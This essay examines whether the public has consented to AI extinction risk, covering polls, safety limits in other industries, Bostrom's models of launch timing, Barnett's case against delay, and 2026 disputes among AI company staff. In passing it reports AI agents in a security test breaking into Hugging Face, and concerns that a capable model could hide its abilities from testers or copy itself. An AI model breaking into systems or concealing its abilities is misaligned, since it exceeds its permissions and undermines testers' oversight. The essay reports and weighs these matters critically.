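These answers show which direction people prefer but not how far they would go. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their power bills or the end of the world, and those who want human control haven't said what they would give up for it. Most people also don't treat the matter as urgent. A poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) titled the report *25% of voters think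 AI could end humanity and don't care*. Some of these voters may care but think voting can't help. Others may have agreed with a dramatic statement because doing so had no consequences for them.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten favored careful development over a race to stay ahead of countries like China, but they split over whether the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Anyone seeking collective consent would have to get it through institutions that many people don't trust to handle AI.

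### Limits in other dangerous industries

Noetel found that 94% of the Australians surveyed expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. But he cites forecasters with good track records who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. A person would have to take about 600,000 flights, or 22 a day for 75 years, to run a 2% risk of dying in one. Noetel estimates that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times that of aviation. The ratio depends on whether risk is counted per flight, per year or per lifetime, but the forecast risk from AI is higher on any reasonable choice.

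Regulators in these industries set limits before anything goes wrong. Aircraft designers have to show that a failure capable of destroying the plane should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. American regulators aim to keep each nuclear reactor's chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, and its chance of a large early release of radioactivity below about 1 in 100,000. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread over 20 years comes to about 1 in 190 a year. That is more than 500 times the limit for a large release, and even the worst reactor accident in history killed only a tiny fraction of the world's population.

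Some limits on risk become stricter as the number of possible victims rises. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have allowed a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident that kills ten or more people, but only 1 in 10 million of one that kills a hundred or more, so a tenfold rise in deaths requires a hundredfold drop in probability. Jones's model does not add this extra weight to large disasters.

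Developers can object that these comparisons ignore AI's benefits. A society might reasonably tolerate more danger from something that could end most disease than from an airline that offers a quicker trip to Chicago. Regulators do allow larger risks for larger gains, as with harsh drugs for fatal cancers. But the patient who takes such a drug chooses it and bears the risk himself. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. Psychologists later attributed much of the difference to dread and unfamiliarity. The risk of extinction from AI is imposed, dreaded and unfamiliar, so under either explanation people would tolerate little of it.

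Demonstrating compliance is a harder problem. Aviation regulators understand the machines they certify and have decades of crashes to learn from. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that developers should have to prove their systems safe before release, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do, but conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement for AI. He proposed starting with a few things that a system must never do, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or giving away military secrets. He wrote that meeting those conditions would not make a system safe, but that trying to meet them would force developers to learn how to control what they build.

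Häggström also wants developers to carry the burden of proof, and he judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages. When a reader of his blog asked for the calculation behind that estimate, he declined to give one, saying the uncertainties are so large that any figures would be decorative. That is honest, but it leaves a company that disputes his estimate with nothing specific to refute. This doesn't help the company much, because his argument requires only that nobody can show the risk to be small.

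### Whether haste would forfeit the benefits

People who argue for accepting the risk usually point to sick people whom AI might save. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own, and Yudkowsky spent several years trying to hasten AI before changing his mind. But they reply in an online supplement, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that "rushing ahead destroys those benefits". They write that people would die because of a delay, except that superintelligence would kill the same people anyway.

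They think the sick have better options. Ordinary medical research can continue, with help from AI systems built for narrow tasks, and people who die before a cure arrives could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. They reserve their contempt for a few people who, they write, privately admit that they would risk every child on the planet for a small chance at their own immortality. They call this "mustache-twirling villainy" and recommend brain preservation to these people too.

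This argument depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the risk. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, rushing to build it doesn't help the sick, and brain preservation is the better bet even if its chance of working is tiny. If the risk is 10% or 20%, as Musk estimates, rushing would probably deliver the cures, while nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. A dying person who believed that could reasonably prefer to take the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger point when they deny that the choice is between now and never, because that doesn't depend on their estimate.

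They also object that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families. Even if all the dying consented, that would not be enough. A terminally ill patient may try an experimental drug that has a one-in-five chance of killing him, but not one that has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone in the building. Bostrom's 2026 comparison with risky surgery faces the same objection, because the risk in his case falls on the whole world.

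### The demand for public buy-in

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it, which the statement calls "strong public buy-in". The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories in its report on the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported over 50,000.

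The statement goes well beyond the one on extinction risk that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in 2023, which mentioned neither a prohibition nor the public. Under the second condition, developers would have to wait if the public didn't want superintelligence, even if scientists all agreed it was safe.

Its weakness is that it gives no test for either condition. Buy-in could mean a favorable poll, a referendum or a treaty, and "strong" could mean 55% or 90%. Scientific consensus is hard to imagine while respected researchers put the risk anywhere from zero to 99%. An opponent could fairly call the prohibition indefinite. Russell, who signed it, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition of scientific consensus better than the condition of public buy-in.

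Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. The institute had asked only 2,000 Americans, so its result doesn't show what people in other countries think.

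### What developers reply

Developers have rarely claimed that the public has consented. OpenAI came closest to addressing consent in May 2023, when Altman and two colleagues wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, but admitted that they did not know how to design a process for this. OpenAI then paid for experiments in public consultation, and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The participants had a say in how AI should behave, but neither company asked them whether it should build superintelligence, or at what risk.

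The more common answer is that companies cannot stop alone. Russell says the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but would fall behind competitors and then be replaced at investors' insistence. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports that Russell described one unnamed chief executive as frightened of the technology but unable to slow down for fear of being overtaken. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter that summarized the Diary of a CEO interview, an AI chief executive told Russell that governments will act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster would be the best case. All of these accounts come from Russell, a critic, and the executives have not confirmed them under their own names.

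If a careful AI company lowers the total risk, as the counterfactual argument holds, the consent objection is much weaker. A passenger who takes the wheel from a drunk driver doesn't need the other passengers' consent, because they are already in danger and he is reducing it. Anthropic claims to be in roughly that position. Musk was not making this claim when he said in 2024 that the good outcome outweighed the bad, so the objection applies fully to his remark. But companies that make the claim may be wrong. Whether a careful company lowers the total risk is disputed, and the companies have judged this themselves, with a great deal of money depending on the answer.

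Calling for regulation partly answers the objection, since it invites a public body to decide. Altman did so as early as 2015. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by the autumn of 2026, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models were asking for a slowdown so that government rules could catch up. Such a request answers the objection better when the company also supports a particular law that would bind it. The companies' record on this is mixed, and they split over California's SB 1047.

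A company's call for rules also doesn't settle what it may do before those rules exist. On this objection, it would still need the consent of the people it puts at risk.

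## 2024 to 2026: The case that people alive today gain from the gamble

Unless medicine makes radical progress, nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. A superintelligence that could stop people from aging might save many of them. Building it might therefore be a good bet for the same people it endangers, even at high odds of disaster.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the fullest version of this argument, and Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprinted his abstract that February. The paper surprised readers who knew him for "Astronomical Waste", which ranked safety far above speed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, called it "a bit of a shock". But Bostrom still believed in the danger, and he had long accepted that a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist, favors speed. *Superintelligence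 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, lists the same point. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom thinks the comparison to Russian roulette, which Hunt, Yampolskiy and Russell all drew, is wrong for AI because nobody is safe to begin with, whereas a person who refuses to play roulette is. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small chance of dying each day. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. The patient would want to know how likely the operation is to succeed, how good life would be afterwards,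 and whether a more skillful surgeon might soon be available.

Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He repeated the line in a 2026 interview with Steven Levy of Wired, which Christian quotes in *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. Levy objected that in the pessimists' scenario no more people are born. Bostrom said that he had been very concerned about that, but that in his paper he asks what would be best for the people who already exist.

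He therefore leaves future generations out of the calculation, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether AI systems have moral status. He counts only the length and quality of life that people alive today can expect.

### The go or no-go calculation

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between a worldwide life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. He then supposes that superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, a launch raises life expectancy when

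(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 97%.

This is the break-even formula with k equal to 35. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The calculation assumes that everyone gets the longer life. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 1 in 80,000.

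In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the share of humanity that dies. Another reader pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then be as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. It might even be better, since the survivors could rebuild, yet hardly anyone would approve of it. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance.

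On his website he writes that it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise life expectancy, but on LessWrong he calls this "plausible". "Plausible" fits the evidence better, because nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure aging or who would get the cure.

### When waiting makes AI safer

A patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, and Bostrom's next model lets humanity do the same. Each year of safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk, while people go on dying of other causes. If the launch comes after t years, with a risk of p by then, an average person can expect

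40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p) × 1,400 years of life.

The first part counts the years before the launch. The rest multiplies the chance of living to see the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by about two percentage points. But in this model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, a loss of 2% of the population. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best wait is only eight months.

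| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is worthwhile only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If the research achieves nothing, people die during the delay without any reduction in risk. If it halves the risk every year, a delay of a few years is enough.

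These short waits depend on a death rate that is much too high. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant risk, Bostrom gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that means about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. Most people now alive are young enough that they will probably die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than his model implies. With the real death rate, the best wait in the example rises from eight months to roughly ten years. If the risk were 5% and research removed a tenth of it each year, launching immediately would still be best.

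### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom next considers people who care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and an expected 40 are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, which makes these people more cautious.

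He then supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good. That makes people impatient again, because each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. Finally, he assumes that extra years lose value as a life gets longer, so ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would live 1,390. The table adds one assumption at a time. The limits in its second column follow from his figures, and the waits are his own results for a risk that falls by a tenth each year.

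| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait at a 20% risk | Best wait at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life also twice as good after the launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Under the assumptions in the bottom row, people who waited for the best moment would still launch at a risk of about 18% if the risk started at 20%, and about 21% if it started at 50%.

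Correcting the death rate matters less once Bostrom adds discounting and a better life. In the third row, the correction changes the best wait at a 20% risk from none to about 2.4 years. The remaining reason to hurry comes mostly from impatience to enjoy the better life, and comparatively little from the daily deaths he opens the argument with.

The risk aversion in the bottom row is mild. Bostrom bases it on studies of how people value extra years, but someone that risk-averse would still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. He writes that few people would take such a gamble at 50%, and most would probably refuse it at 40% too. However, building can still be worth the risk to someone much more cautious. A person who would run only a 10% risk of death to double their remaining life should accept a 42% risk to multiply it by 35, if all years count equally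 and the only alternative is never to build.

### A short pause before full deployment

In the models so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have AGI, because researchers could then study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He expects the easy gains to run out after a year or so.

In one of his examples, AGI is available immediately, and research then reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The last column follows from these rates. The example also includes discounting, a better life after the launch and his mild risk aversion.

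| Risk when AGI becomes available | Best pause before full deployment | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

Bostrom calculates that if AGI is still some years away, reaching it sooner is often better, because the best safety research can begin only once it exists. He sums up the strategy of building AGI quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, suppose the risk starts at 20%, AGI would normally take five years, and research would remove 5% of the risk each year until then. If developers could build AGI at once, they would do best to build it and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would still come 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

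The best pause length depends less on the death rate than the earlier results do. When Bostrom lowers mortality during the pause to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause stays at 1.3 years at a 20% risk but grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 50% risk. The real death rate lies between those extremes.

The strategy depends much more on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives reasons but no data. If the burst never came, developers who had hurried would have given up years of ordinary research for nothing. They would also have a system that rivals wanted to match or steal. Häggström's worry that a capable model could hide its abilities from testers applies most strongly at this stage.

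In another model, Bostrom lets developers test the system as they go. At first they don't know which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, is its true risk, and the chance that it fails each test equals its current risk. Their best strategy is to launch early if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. The tests are crude and can seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. When AGI is available immediately and later research is slow, testing lowers the average risk at launch only from 22.9% to 20.6%. Bostrom also notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

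### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He has not worked out what would be best if future generations counted. He told LessWrong readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and so worth examining separately.

He also distinguishes an ideal pause from the kind governments might carry out. A pause could come too early, and people could lose patience before it mattered. It could drive research into secret or military programs, or let computing power build up and then produce a sudden leap. It could require a powerful enforcement agency, or become permanent. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since it would end automatically when a rival caught up.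 But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, which would often be too short for the pauses that come out best in his own models.

Häggström suspects that these qualifications will let Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever somebody objects to it. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general endorsement of acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Some of Bostrom's sentences are easy to read that way. For example, he calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that the analogy holds only if future people don't count.

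Häggström also leaves out the conditions when he writes that launching at a 95% risk is the best choice in some of the models. That result holds when safety research makes no progress and distant years count as much as near ones. With a 3% discount rate and still no progress, the best choice in the same model is never to launch if the risk is 50% or more.

### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett agrees with Bostrom about people alive today and goes further. He has a financial interest in rapid progress because Mechanize, the company he co-founded in 2025, aims to see AI automate the whole economy. That interest justifies checking his arguments carefully, but not rejecting them.

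In a 2025 post on a forum for effective altruists, Barnett attacked what he considers their standard reason for slowing AI down. "Astronomical Waste" argues that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs a long delay, and the standard reasoning adds that slowing AI would provide such a cut. Barnett objects that an asteroid could end all complex life, whereas AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity might build a civilization of their own. To justify delay, he argues, someone who cares impartially about well-being has to show that this civilization would be worth less than a human one. He thinks most people who want delay haven't tried to show this and are really expressing a preference for their own species.

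Extinction would still be a disaster for the people it killed, so he accepts that they would have good reason to want a delay if the chance of extinction were above about 50%. But if that chance is below about 15%, he thinks most people would do better to accept the risk, because AI could cure diseases and perhaps aging in their lifetimes.

A commenter replied that Barnett was making the strong claim, since nobody has shown that AI systems would have lives of any value. Barnett answered that an AI civilization could be much better than ours or much worse, and we don't know which, so people should suspend judgment. But this ignorance is a reason to wait, at least for anyone who cares about the distant future. A surviving humanity could study whether AI systems are conscious and later hand the world over to them if that seemed right, but nobody could reverse human extinction.

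In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Barnett said he gives the distant future little weight, partly because he finds claims about what might happen in millions of years highly speculative. He also objected that counting each of 10²³ possible future people makes the eight billion now alive almost irrelevant, which he called a "ghastly moral stance".

His complaint is fair against a theory that would sacrifice everyone alive to slightly improve the distant future. But people can give future generations some weight without letting their interests override those of everyone else. A living person also has reason to want delay if it makes the cure much more likely to arrive without killing them.

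Whether delay helps at Barnett's 15% limit depends on how fast safety research advances. With the real death rate and all years counting equally, waiting raises the life expectancy of people alive today if research removes more than about 4% of the risk each year. If it removes 10% a year, the best wait is about seven years. Barnett is right to favor speed if he expects very slow progress on safety, or if the better life after AI makes people impatient enough.

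After another reader called a delayed cure a benefit forgone, not a harm, Barnett also argued that a government that blocks medical progress harms the sick, just as a gunman harms a patient by forcing the surgeon to stop operating. The analogy is persuasive only if the operation endangers nobody but the patient. When a reader raised the danger to other people, Barnett acknowledged that his case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low.

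### One operation on eight billion patients

Superintelligence, unlike surgery, would endanger people who had refused it, and Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched it.

Kulveit made a similar criticism on LessWrong, writing that the analysis puts a utilitarian planner in the patient's place. Bostrom denied this, saying that one can work out whether an operation would benefit a patient and still leave the decision to the patient. Likewise, he said, whoever ought to decide about AI can use his calculations. He added that the actual decision would probably come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate.

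His answer justifies doing the calculation, since a doctor also estimates the odds before asking for consent. But it means that even a perfect calculation could not authorize a company to go ahead. The surgery comparison obscures this because the patient who consents to surgery is the person at risk.

People's interests also differ more than the comparison suggests. Someone aged 80 in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and has little time to wait for a cure. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so in his basic model that person loses nothing from a year's delay. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, an immediate launch would be best for the 80-year-old, while the 20-year-old would do best to wait more than 20 years.

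Bostrom acknowledges the conflict. He thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers recommend, it should hurry more than his other models imply.

Bostrom rejects the objection that the old have already had their share of life and gain little from living much past 70, a view that would favor the young and a later launch. He argues that much of what makes old age unattractive is illness and loneliness, and that a cure for aging would remove the illness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

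That study shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's. Bostrom expects concern for family to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for the sake of the young, while young people may want speed for the sake of their parents. This is doubtful, because a few years' delay would deprive some grandparents of the chance of a cure, but a failed launch would kill both them and their grandchildren.

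### Longer lives without superintelligence

The go or no-go calculation assumes that nobody will cure aging without superintelligence. If there is a 10% chance that ordinary research, perhaps with help from weaker AI, would give people alive today the same 1,400-year life expectancy, then their life expectancy without superintelligence is 176 years instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 87%. At a 30% chance, it falls to 68%.

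Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against aging could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, when it would be far safer. On LessWrong, a critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied that technical progress against aging has been slow and that spreading an expensive treatment around the world would be hard. He had also written in the paper that clinical trials take years.

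Some of these reasons to expect little from medicine soon also apply to superintelligence. It would still have to test its treatments on people, and somebody would have to manufacture and distribute them. If that took ten years, many of the people an early launch was meant to save would die anyway.

Several readers asked why Bostrom had left out cryonics, the preservation by freezing that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend to the dying. Bostrom thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but he noted that hardly anyone signs up and that being frozen would cut people off from the lives they know. The chance that preservation works matters for the mortality argument, because if a dying person can get even a modest chance of revival without endangering anyone, that person loses less by waiting for safer AI.

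### Whose future counts

Few people care only about how long they and their contemporaries live. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the paper's person-affecting view to the outlook of somebody willing to kill others to survive. He also applied the same reasoning to people in 1300. If they had 30 years left on average, a 10% chance of 1,400 more years would have been worth an expected 140 years, so by that reasoning they should have accepted a 90% risk of extinction, and most likely nobody alive today would have been born.

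Habryka's comparison with a killer is unfair to people who sincerely believe that ethics concerns benefits and harms to particular individuals. Many of them would sacrifice a great deal for other existing people. His historical example is harder to answer, because it shows what their view permits when no other considerations count.

Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on amenities for voters than on managing nuclear waste, and leave large debts to their successors. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked a simple question did not rate extinction as uniquely bad.

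This evidence suggests that most people care more about the living than about distant generations, but it doesn't suggest that they would refuse to sacrifice anything for humanity's survival. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years before launch instead of eight months. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%, and they could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

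The next table uses the same risk and rate of progress throughout. Its last row assumes that humanity's future could last a billion equally valuable years, as in the earlier discussion of "Astronomical Waste".

| Whose interests count | Best wait |
|---|---|
| An 80-year-old | None |
| An average living person in Bostrom's model | 8 months |
| The same person, willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years |
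| A healthy 20-year-old | More than 20 years |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | About 160 years |

Attitudes to risk make much less difference. In the version with discounting and a better life after the launch, the best wait rises from zero to 1.1 years with mild risk aversion and to 1.9 years with the strongest risk aversion Bostrom considers. Bankman-Fried would have gambled the world because he was risk-neutral, but Bostrom's average person can dislike gambling and still favor an early launch, because that person expects to die anyway and doesn't count anybody who comes later.

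The 160-year wait would be too long if humanity faced other dangers that superintelligence could remove. If the chance of extinction from other causes were 0.1% a year, somebody who counted all future generations would wait about 29 years. Bostrom mentions such dangers as a further reason for speed. He also said on LessWrong that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favor developing AI much more slowly.

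## July to December 2026: The companies' odds become a public dispute

On July 30, 2026, a reporter from the celebrity news site TMZ asked Sam Altman on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Altman said the odds were "very low" but wouldn't give a number or a range. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he said that anyone willing to give an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or predicting the future.

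He was right that nobody can be exact, but "very low" is also an estimate, and it covers a wide range. It could honestly describe a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or a one-in-a-million chance, which amounts to 8,000.

OpenAI had just given people a reason to ask by disclosing that month that AI agents in one of its security tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) contrasts that disclosure with the advice Musk gave in an interview recorded the day before. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Six weeks after Altman's answer, one researcher went much further than the letter.

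### A resignation and two replies

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on training AI models, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

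Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that Coxon said in an interview he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. But he expected a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

If he is right about the paranoia, the counterfactual argument is weaker. A company that takes part at a 25% risk because it expects its rivals to run a 30% risk makes everyone less safe if the rivals would have run only 22%.

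Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, added that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his next sentence: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

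These are three different claims. Coxon described what the people building AI believe "could" happen by the end of the decade, and "could" can mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Hubinger gave a probability, but it was his own estimate and covered ten years. Marks gave no probability and included outcomes in which some people survive.

Marks's remark about seniority is the most interesting of the three, because one might expect the people with the most money and status at stake to worry least, but it is only one person's impression. Senior staff see more of the unreleased models, which would make their fear useful evidence about the risk. But many of them also joined Anthropic early, when it mainly attracted people who already feared AI, and that would explain the pattern even if they had learned nothing from the models.

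He also explained that companies carry on because they face commercial pressure and fear "less responsible" competitors. Only the second reason can justify building AI under the counterfactual argument. Neither Marks nor Hubinger wrote that AI's benefits were worth a 10% chance of extinction, so their posts are not evidence that Anthropic's staff accept the risk for those benefits.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon never explained what people are supposed to do about the risk. Coxon did ask his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, but he had less to offer everyone else.

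### Was it marketing?

Many people concluded that the warnings were meant to help Anthropic sell shares in its upcoming public offering. Axios reported that Hubinger's post, weeks before an offering that could value the company at $2 trillion, was widely seen as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". According to the marketing theory, investors would pay for a product they believed was so powerful that it might end the world. Some critics added that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted rules that only large, established companies could afford to follow.

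Coxon's finances count against the theory in his case. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their stock outright, and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he would profit if fear made all AI companies look valuable. But he called OpenAI irresponsible in a post with more than 115 million views, which would be an unlikely way to promote the company.

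Another reason the theory fits Hubinger poorly is that he said his own company has no plan for controlling dangerously powerful AI and isn't clearly on track to find one. Saying so gives investors a reason to stay away and regulators a reason to step in, whereas saying only that AI is dangerously powerful might attract investors.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company's warnings did not ruin the sale, but it is unclear whether they helped, because nobody knows how much the company would have raised if it had said less about the risks.

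Musk made a different accusation at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in mid-September. He thought people should believe OpenAI and Anthropic when they call their models extremely dangerous. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that he found it absurd for the companies to talk about a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like. He compared it to a crazy kind of four-dimensional chess.

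The counterfactual argument, if sound, resolves the contradiction, because a careful company needs money to compete with careless ones. But the company would still have a conflict of interest, since shareholders will want growth that its leaders may have to refuse. Musk was also a strange person to raise the point, since he was giving odds of 10% to 20% in 2024 while raising billions for xAI.

His proposal was better than his accusation. He suggested that AI companies let their competitors test each new model before release, so that no company judges its own models. This could start quickly and without a new regulator. Competitors have a strong incentive to find faults, but they might also exaggerate them, and companies that train their models in similar ways may miss the same faults.

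### Newport calls it a threat

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and critic of the industry, took the posts as sincere and was angrier than the people who thought the posts were advertising. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that representatives of an American company were claiming to build something they considered a weapon of mass destruction, which they probably couldn't keep from going off by accident, and that they had "no interest in stopping".

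"Threat" is the wrong word for what Hubinger said. Someone who makes a threat says he will do harm unless he gets something, while Hubinger described a harm that he says he is trying to prevent. He is more like an engineer who warns that a plant may explode and then goes back to work there. Whether that is admirable or disgraceful depends on the work he does there. Newport is also wrong to say that anyone declared a lack of interest in stopping, at least in the posts he quotes.

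He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents, those with hacking tools, few limits on their actions, an underlying model without its usual safeguards, and days to run unsupervised. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop improving these agents with "essentially zero impact" on projected revenue. If he is right, neither the benefits of AI nor commercial pressure would justify continuing, and the only remaining reason would be fear of rivals.

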